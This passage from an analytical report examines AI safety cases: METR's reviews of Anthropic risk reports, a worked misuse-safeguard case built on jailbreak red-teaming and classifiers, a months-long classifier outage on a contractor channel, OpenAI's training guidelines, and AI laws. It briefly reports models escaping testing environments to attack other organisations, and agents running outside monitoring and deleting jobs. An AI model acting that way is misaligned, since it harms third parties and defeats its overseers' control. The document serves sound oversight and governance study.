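One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR rated this reporting error as a significant issue because it turned a missing response into a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

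### METR's objections to the argument

The February report doesn't mark its main claims, so METR picked out five and rated each one:

| Claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
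| There is very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, will cause a catastrophe by automating research | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model lacks this ability, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

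In the second row, METR accepted that the model couldn't automate research and that the risk was very low, but it wasn't sure that the low risk followed from the model's inability. This doubt about the inference is an undercutting defeater.

One weakness was the use of AI research as a proxy for other fields. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity, but the report gave no argument for this. Anthropic could, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields or run trials of how much a model helps people in each. METR said it lacked the expertise to settle the question itself.

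The more serious gap was that research can speed up enormously without being fully automated. METR's example is an AI system that writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people decide what to work on. If those tasks take up 90% of a project and AI does them ten times faster, the project would take 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, so research would go more than five times as fast. The claim that the model can't fully automate research would still be true, but the danger Anthropic was worried about could arise anyway.

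### How a conclusion can outlive its argument

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. A conclusion can be true even if the evidence and reasoning offered for it are inadequate. For example, the warehouse robot may well stop for a crouching worker, even if every test used an upright dummy.

METR had two outside reasons for agreeing with the verdict. It had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated a scientific field. The lack of such claims is decent evidence because many people had access to the model and some would have been keen to announce such a result. Anthropic had also sent METR non-public material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but wasn't enough by itself. METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had used only the evidence in the report.

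Poor support for a verdict matters even when the verdict is right, because a company must decide whether to release a model before it has evidence from months of public use. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it never gets that evidence. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 45% would also have given a more dangerous model the same clean result.

METR's grades somewhat understate how weak it found the report's argument. METR reserved its worst grade, "critical", for faults that made it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion, and it gave no fault that grade. But METR already had good reasons from outside the report to believe the conclusion, and it wrote that without them it might have called some of the faults critical.

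### Two corrections

On 27 April METR had sent Anthropic two versions of its review. One judged the report as it stood, and the other assumed two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and it would add "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. The survey had asked about modest improvements, so omitting the word made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

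For the updated review, METR dropped the two issues that these changes would fix and kept the rest. It again found that the evidence was inadequate but the conclusion was right. The corrections would make the report describe the survey accurately but would not improve the survey itself. METR recommended that people read the original review.

METR's review took from 6 March to 8 May. Like the DeepMind review, it came too late to address the current question. METR warned in it that neither the review nor the report's argument applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

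### From "can it?" to "how much faster?"

With each model, it became harder to find evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to put first. METR wrote that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to give a more confident answer.

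The August report put more weight on speed, the issue METR had found missing in February. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would be as true of 1.2 as of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly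 two" would have been more informative. DeepMind's diagram had similarly dropped a qualifier.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk becomes high. The warning also has to be prompt, and METR's finding appeared nearly four months after 15 July.

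METR published a wider study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

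This "twice" measures something different from the one in Anthropic's report. METR compares the pace of progress now with the pace before, while Anthropic compares the pace of research now with what it would be without AI. Suppose, for example, that progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 0.6 of the extra unit. Without AI the pace would be 1.4, so AI is speeding things up by a factor of 2/1.4, or about 1.4. Progress could therefore double on METR's measure while the speedup on Anthropic's measure is well below two.

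Some people at METR draw a firmer conclusion, including Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes as writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seems to have been crossed already. An estimate of the acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when Mowshowitz includes recent internal models, which outsiders never see.

### Who can stop or edit a review

For much of 2026, Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the May review to Anthropic before publication. METR describes this mainly as a check for sensitive information, but Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It used neither power, although the review was unfavourable. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This reduced the danger of a veto, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

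Other work was done on different terms. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a September summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could then review and edit the draft before METR signed off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't change their conclusions.

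On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would give a METR team access like an employee's and let the team report its findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

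The terms compare as follows:

| Work | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's research section (May) | Supplementary document, answers to questions | Veto or redact; did neither |
| Summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Review and edit |
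| Review of the August report's misalignment section (October) | The internal report only | Veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration (November) | Internal training data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redact non-public information; did so heavily |
| Embedded team (announced in October) | Access like an employee's | Require certain redactions; no veto |

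For the November assessment, METR saw far more between 12 August and 29 October than it had for the May review, although Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

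That reason is commercially convenient, but anyone who fears that AI research is moving too fast should also hesitate to publish advice on speeding it up. Still, the omission means outsiders can't follow the argument from evidence to conclusion, and letting them do so is the main purpose of a safety case. They have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of the February report had to trust 16 members of staff.

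METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. It warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, which is a good reason for a second team to examine it under the same confidentiality. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain the full report.

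Trusting METR also means trusting its independence, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too little. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

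The May review is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, because METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate while Anthropic held a veto. Gyges's other complaint is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

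## Misuse safeguards: an example argument and a gap at Anthropic

When a model could help a novice build a weapon, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep that help away from people who would misuse it. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the case for a dangerously capable model depends on such mitigations.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The goal is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set threshold. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate models, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. It also checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks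 (ways of getting round the safeguards).

The attackers in this case are novices with less than $30,000 to spend. A separate claim, supported by expert judgement, is that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping such people.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get useful answers while the safeguards are on. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards, and records how long the tester took. For each tester, this gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

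Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to overstate the danger. The testers are therefore more skilled than the expected attackers, may start with the easiest requests, earn a bonus for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. The developer doesn't ban their accounts, because bans would interrupt the search. Instead, it adds the time they would have lost to bans, based on a separate test.

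The hours alone don't show whether the safeguards are good enough, because an attacker might be willing to spend them. Clymer and colleagues therefore calculate the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the threshold. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

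The testers' results affect *p*(*t*). The paper assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but each request takes longer, so they make the same progress later. The paper doesn't give a full set of inputs, so the values below are invented.

| Input | Invented value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | Expert judgement |
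| How long attackers keep trying | Three-quarters stop after 2 months, the rest after 8 | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | 0 after 2 months, 0.2% after 8 | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | 0.4% after 2 months, 2.8% after 8 | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Requests per day to the unprotected assistant | 1 | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
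| Extra time per request to get round the safeguards | 3 days | Red-team tests |

Without the assistant, the average chance of success is a quarter of 0.2%, or 0.05%, so the expected damage is 20 × $1 billion × 0.05% = $10 million a year. With the unprotected assistant, the average chance is 1% and the expected damage is $200 million a year.

Requests that would take an attacker one day without safeguards take four days with them. An attacker who keeps going for eight months therefore makes only two months' worth of progress and has a 0.4% chance of success. One who stops after two months makes about two weeks' worth, which is too little to succeed under the model's assumptions. The expected damage is now $20 million, so the uplift is $10 million a year instead of $190 million. If the threshold is $50 million, the assistant passes.

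Only the last row of the table comes directly from the red-team tests. If the experts have underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the uplift is $100 million and the assistant fails, even though the test results haven't changed. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that a case very sensitive to the model's details needs caution. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

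The shape of the testers' curves matters as well as the average time. Suppose a tester needs a month to find a jailbreak, which then works immediately on every request. An attacker who spends eight months gets seven months of full help. If the chance of success starts from zero at two weeks and rises evenly between the points in the table, the uplift is about $130 million. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on any request in the dangerous area.

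### Three months until the threshold

An assistant that passes before release may fail afterward because many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. So in the example case, the developer keeps paying testers after release and lets them use anything an attacker could find. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

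To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop having any effect. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their projects, and it passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer who notices immediately and responds within a month has two months to spare. If the developer takes more than two months to notice, a response that uses the full month comes too late.

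Neither figure should be carried over to a real product. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month figure arbitrarily, and the three-month figure, like the uplift, depends on inputs that rest on judgment. They also acknowledge that the approach doesn't work for harm that someone could cause within days. Even so, their case has a measurable sign that it is about to stop holding, which DeepMind's four-month limit on its scheming case lacked.

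But this signal measures only how hard it is to get past safeguards that are switched on. The case also depends on the developer keeping the safeguards in place for as long as people use the assistant. The support for this is the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Neither addresses the possibility that the developer will turn the safeguards off by mistake.

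### What Anthropic claimed in February

Anthropic had made a real argument of this type by then. In May 2025 it released its first models with biological-weapons classifiers and published a report on the safeguards. Anthropic wrote there that it manually vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers, and that the vetting covered their organisations' legitimacy and security.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains the updated argument, along with the company's case on automated research. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It wasn't sure how dangerous its best models would be without safeguards, so the rating depended heavily on the classifiers.

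The main assumption was that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly, or made the answers worse, would be of limited use. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerned how hard it was to find a better one. Its bug bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had more than 100 active participants a month. Testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic admitted that fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped. But it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the classifiers' launch.

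Anthropic listed exceptions to the classifiers' coverage: a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a government product for people with security clearances, and "a few hundred total users" elsewhere. A reader would naturally conclude that the classifiers screened everyone else who used its most capable models. Anthropic also listed eight routes by which an attacker might get sustained help, one of them redacted. Each of the seven published routes involved evading a safeguard, stealing the model or abusing an exemption, and none involved a channel where the classifiers were off by accident.

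The closest thing to such a route was a footnote about periods when the classifiers that screen answers might be down. Anthropic said it would treat these periods as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" periods when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected them to be rare. When Anthropic wrote the footnote, the classifiers had already been off on one channel for about nine months.

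### The contractor channel

Anthropic gets training feedback by paying outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic, according to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

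The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It accepts that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

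*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, reports that the February assessment left the contractor channel out of scope. The February verdict therefore depended on full safeguard coverage outside the listed exemptions, but the assessment did not state this as a claim that anyone could check. The 50,000 contractors are nearly five times as many as the exempt people at the life-sciences company and the few hundred others combined.

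The commentary, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz all describe the gap, but none explains how Anthropic found it. The company couldn't have found it from the classifiers' own records, because the flag had turned the classifiers off.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for misuse in every message that people had sent through the channel in those eleven months. According to The Next Web, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

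This is fairly good evidence against the threat Anthropic considers most likely. If Sonnet 5 missed half of all dangerous conversations and an attacker had held 20 of them, the probability of missing all 20 would be about one in a million, assuming each had an independent chance of detection. The review is weaker evidence against an attacker who disguised every request in the same way, since the misses would not be independent, or against one who needed only one answer.

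Anthropic considers serious harm unlikely because it assumes an attacker would need help over weeks, which is also why it focused on universal jailbreaks in February. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could matter, because someone might be stuck on one problem. Anthropic had acknowledged uncertainty about short interactions in February. The assumption is also less reassuring for this channel, because contractors who talk to a model for a living could easily have had weeks of access.

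In August Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The classifiers were running on the channel again by then, so the change reflected past risk there, not a continuing danger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry is that it may have made other mistakes like this one. It is right to worry, because the gap is a rebutting defeater for the expectation that outages would be rare, and restoring the classifiers on one channel doesn't show that they are running everywhere else.

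Other entries in the August report support this concern. In one, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In another, an employee's AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring and deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is points out that people discovered the agents because of the deletions. In both cases, Anthropic had built a safeguard but either wrongly believed that it applied or hadn't checked.

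### Effectiveness and coverage

A claim that safeguards prevent misuse needs evidence that they work where they run, and separate evidence that they run everywhere the goal covers. The February argument had plenty of evidence that the safeguards worked where they ran. But people in the bug bounty attacked a special version of the model with the classifiers on, so the bounty could not provide evidence about the contractor platform, however long it lasted.

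The two combine in a simple way. If classifiers cover a share *c* of dangerous requests and miss a share *m* of those they see, the share that gets through is:

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

In an invented example, classifiers cover 98% of dangerous requests and miss 1% of those they cover. About 3% of dangerous requests get through, two-thirds of them because no classifier covers them. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% would take a great deal of work and still let 2.1% through, whereas covering the remaining 2% of requests would reduce the total to 1%.

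Even this is optimistic if the developer estimates *c* from ordinary traffic. A channel might carry 2% of all conversations but most of the dangerous ones, because an attacker who knows about it has no reason to use another. The contractor channel, however, wasn't open to the public, and an attacker would first have had to learn that its classifiers were off. Those are reasons to think the risk was smaller than you would infer from the number of exchanges, but they depend on luck and obscurity rather than the safeguard.

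The pharmacy's dose filter could fail in the same way. If the chatbot in the pharmacy's phone app bypasses the filter, the test report is still accurate, but it describes a different system from the one the app's customers use.

Anthropic had some evidence of coverage in February. It regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. It also said it periodically inventoried its models to check whether the safeguards still applied. These were the right kinds of check, but the published list of environments didn't include the contractor platform. Testing through the company's ordinary service might not have helped either, because the flag affected the contractors' traffic and the test prompts might not have carried it.

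### Records that would have shown the gap

Several ordinary records could have revealed the problem long before April 2026:

| Record | What it would have contained | When it would have shown the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage log, with the number of exchanges sent and checked on each channel | About 400,000 a day sent by contractors, none checked | First day |
| Configuration check, comparing everyone whose classifiers are off with the approved exemptions | About 50,000 people missing from the approved list | First comparison |
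| Test prompt that the classifiers should block, sent through each channel with its usual settings | An answer, or a refusal by the model, with no block recorded | First test |
| Expiry date on the flag | A request to renew an internal-use flag for outside contractors | First renewal, by August 2025 with a 90-day limit |

The coverage log is the most useful of these because it doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular channel. But the flag must not be able to switch the log off, and the list of channels must come from somewhere other than the safety team's own inventory. Otherwise, the list will omit any channel the team has forgotten. Records of computing use would be a good source, since a company has to count the traffic it pays to run.

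An expiry date is weaker because someone can renew a setting without checking it. It would still have forced someone to decide whether to renew, whereas the real flag could stay on indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends similar measures, including logs that keep running when someone disables blocking, a record of the settings for each task, and regular test probes. It warns that these add work and complexity, but the extra work and complexity seem easy to justify for 133 million exchanges with models that Anthropic thought might help build biological weapons.

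The lack of flags was also a clue. Contractors were asking for dangerous material as part of their job, and Sonnet 5 later flagged 378 of their red-teaming transcripts. Working classifiers would probably have flagged many of these at the time. When a channel used by red-teamers produces no flags, a broken classifier is therefore a more likely explanation than well-behaved users. An alarm for too few flags, rather than too many, could have caught this.

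The continuous red-teaming that Clymer and colleagues propose would probably have missed the gap. Their testers attack a copy of the safeguards, and a flag on another channel wouldn't have changed how long their attacks took, so the estimated risk would have stayed low for all eleven months. The coverage log would have to feed into the case separately, with its own trigger for a review. In their simulation, complete failure of the safeguards pushes the risk over the threshold after three months. The simulation uses a different population of users, but it suggests that eleven months is a long time for a gap to last.

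A trigger would also have helped with timing. The gap closed in April, but the lower rating did not appear until the next scheduled report, on 14 August. For those four months, anyone relying on the February document would have read that the risk was very low and that exemptions outside the two large groups covered a few hundred people. Anthropic could have attached a correction to that document as soon as it knew about the contractors, without waiting for the transcript review to finish.

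## Rules that require or ask for a safety case

Anthropic wrote its risk reports under its own policy and decided for itself when to correct them. Other rules, some of them laws, now specify what developers must put in writing. Some require an argument that the system is safe enough, others require documents describing what the developer does, and others require a process such as an audit. A developer can meet the document and process requirements without explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

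### Health software in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England introduced DCB0129, its standard for makers of health software, in 2009. The current version dates from 2018 and applies to all health software, including AI products. The manufacturer must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report.

The hazard log is the working record. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers for every update. The safety case report summarises that work and uses it to argue that the product is safe. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for a study of AI in emergency calls, says the argument usually has to show that the manufacturer has understood and sufficiently addressed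 every relevant risk.

Suppose a hospital wanted to buy the pharmacy's chatbot. The hazard log would have a row for dangerous doses, with the dose filter as the mitigation, a reference to the test report and a rating of the remaining risk. The safety case report would cite the log in arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable. A reviewer with both documents could check whether the conclusion accounts for every row, including any still open.

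A clinical safety officer has to approve the report. The manufacturer appoints the officer, a clinician with a current professional registration and training in risk management. Registration gives the officer a personal reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them independent. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may develop the main documents as well as review them, so the person who signs a safety case may also have written it.

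Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital must also have its own safety officer assess the product in the place where staff will use it. The manufacturer's case can cover many hospitals, but each hospital needs its own assessment. A children's hospital, for example, would have to look much more closely at doses that depend on weight.

### A duty that most hospitals can't show they meet

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which means considering them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. This legal duty is weaker than people suggest when they call the standards mandatory, as they often do. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A change that took effect in July 2025 allows new standards to say "must comply", and another in February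 2026 allows them to bind software suppliers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

For now, a manufacturer's main reason to comply is to sell to the NHS. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes checks on DCB0129 as a routine part of buying software. Compliance is poor, however. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and got usable compliance figures from 147. Across those 147, 17.3% of the digital tools in use had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented safety case, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Sixteen organisations had no documented safety case for any of their tools.

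These figures show only whether the paperwork is on file. A hospital may have lost its copy of a safety case that the manufacturer wrote, and a safety case on file may be a bad one. The organisations also seem to have counted differently, since some hospital trusts reported three tools in total and one reported 1,115. Still, a hospital can't use a safety case it can't find, and Oskrochi and colleagues point out that nobody monitors compliance centrally. Mistakes in such software can go unnoticed for a long time. After a coding error in QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients.

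NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and named AI governance as a critical gap. Participants also asked for stricter rules for riskier products, better monitoring after release and clearer consequences for breaking the rules. NHS England accepts that the current text doesn't adequately address the risks of AI. It also notes that developers now update software in short cycles instead of delivering it once.

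A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the standard's official entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). NHS England will next report on the responses and propose an approach. The 2018 version remains active in the meantime.

### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases that apply while a model is still in training. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The documentation it asks for now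 may therefore fall short of a safety case.

Most earlier safety cases for frontier models addressed whether to release a finished model, and the York researchers had criticised this, among other things. OpenAI had good reason to start earlier. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. A safety case written for the release decision would have come too late to prevent that.

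The documentation should cover training against misaligned behaviour, the sealed environments that contain the models, and live monitoring. The way people are supposed to challenge it is more unusual, and Bu (卜) describes this in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report.

Once the training team has written its case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the training run.

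Internal oversight bodies, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to verify its claims. If someone discovers a problem that might undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

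The dissent report directly counters confirmation bias by making criticism somebody's job, and it also creates a record. The Straits Times reports that two employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the escapes. The executives ignored the warning and told them testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. Under the new guidelines, the same warning in a dissent report would need an answer. That answer could still be a bad one, so the reviewers who read it matter a great deal.

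Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that somebody stops a dangerous run. Suppose there are three reviewers and each has a 50% chance of recognising the danger, independently of the others. The chance that the run goes ahead is one in eight if any one of them can stop it, but one in two if stopping it takes a majority. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, which wants to finish the model.

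The rule on pausing may be the most valuable of the four. It applies when a problem is discovered, whereas Anthropic waited for its next scheduled report to correct its February rating. It also covers any problem that might undermine the case, so staff don't have to prove that it does before they act. Someone still has to decide which problems count, and when a training run is expensive, people have a reason to decide that a new problem doesn't count.

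The guidelines are OpenAI's own, and the company can change them. Bu reports that the company was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. The guidelines also depend on people feeling free to disagree, and in the weeks that followed, several former employees questioned whether people could disagree freely.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because few people have written more of these reports.

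OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had helped to lead its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say their own conduct was normal under the working norms of the time. This is one side of a dispute, but even a mistaken belief that critics lose their jobs would weaken the dissent reports, because a frightened employee could fill one with minor objections.

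### What the laws on frontier models ask for

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules for developers of the most capable models. None of the three American laws requires a safety case. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it asks the developer to justify its conclusion.

| Rule | What the developer has to produce or do | Argument, documents or process? |
|---|---|---|
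| DCB0129 (England, health software) | Hazard log and clinical safety case report, approved by a clinical safety officer | Argument, supported by documents and a process |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Safety documentation, dissent report and reply, senior review | Process now; a full argument is the aspiration |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Documents |
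| RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety framework, incident reports | Documents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Process |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, and a report on each model that justifies accepting its risks | Argument, supported by documents |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require them to argue that the model is safe enough.

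A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, for example by replacing "we will pause training if the model passes test X" with "we may consider pausing where appropriate," which is almost impossible to break.

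New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fast reporting would help keep a safety case up to date, but an incident report isn't an argument either.

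Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on the standard that auditors apply. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework could pass a company that committed to almost nothing in that framework. Auditors of British military safety cases made a similar mistake.

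The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risks. A provider can sign the code of practice to show that it complies. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a framework and, for each model, a safety and security model report. There they must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

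Those requirements cover much of what a safety case needs. The second would have been useful for DeepMind's scheming case, which had only a time limit. But the code doesn't require the developer to set out claims and link each one to its evidence, so a reviewer may still have to reconstruct the argument from prose, as METR did with Anthropic's report. The reports go to the AI Office and aren't automatically made public, so outsiders may not be able to check them.

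One document can serve several of these rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices align with both the Californian law and the EU code. It groups California's "catastrophic" risks and the EU's "systemic" risks under one term. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get round human oversight. This saves duplicated work, but a framework describes how a company assesses models in general, so it can't replace the argument about a particular model.

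### How the published frameworks scored

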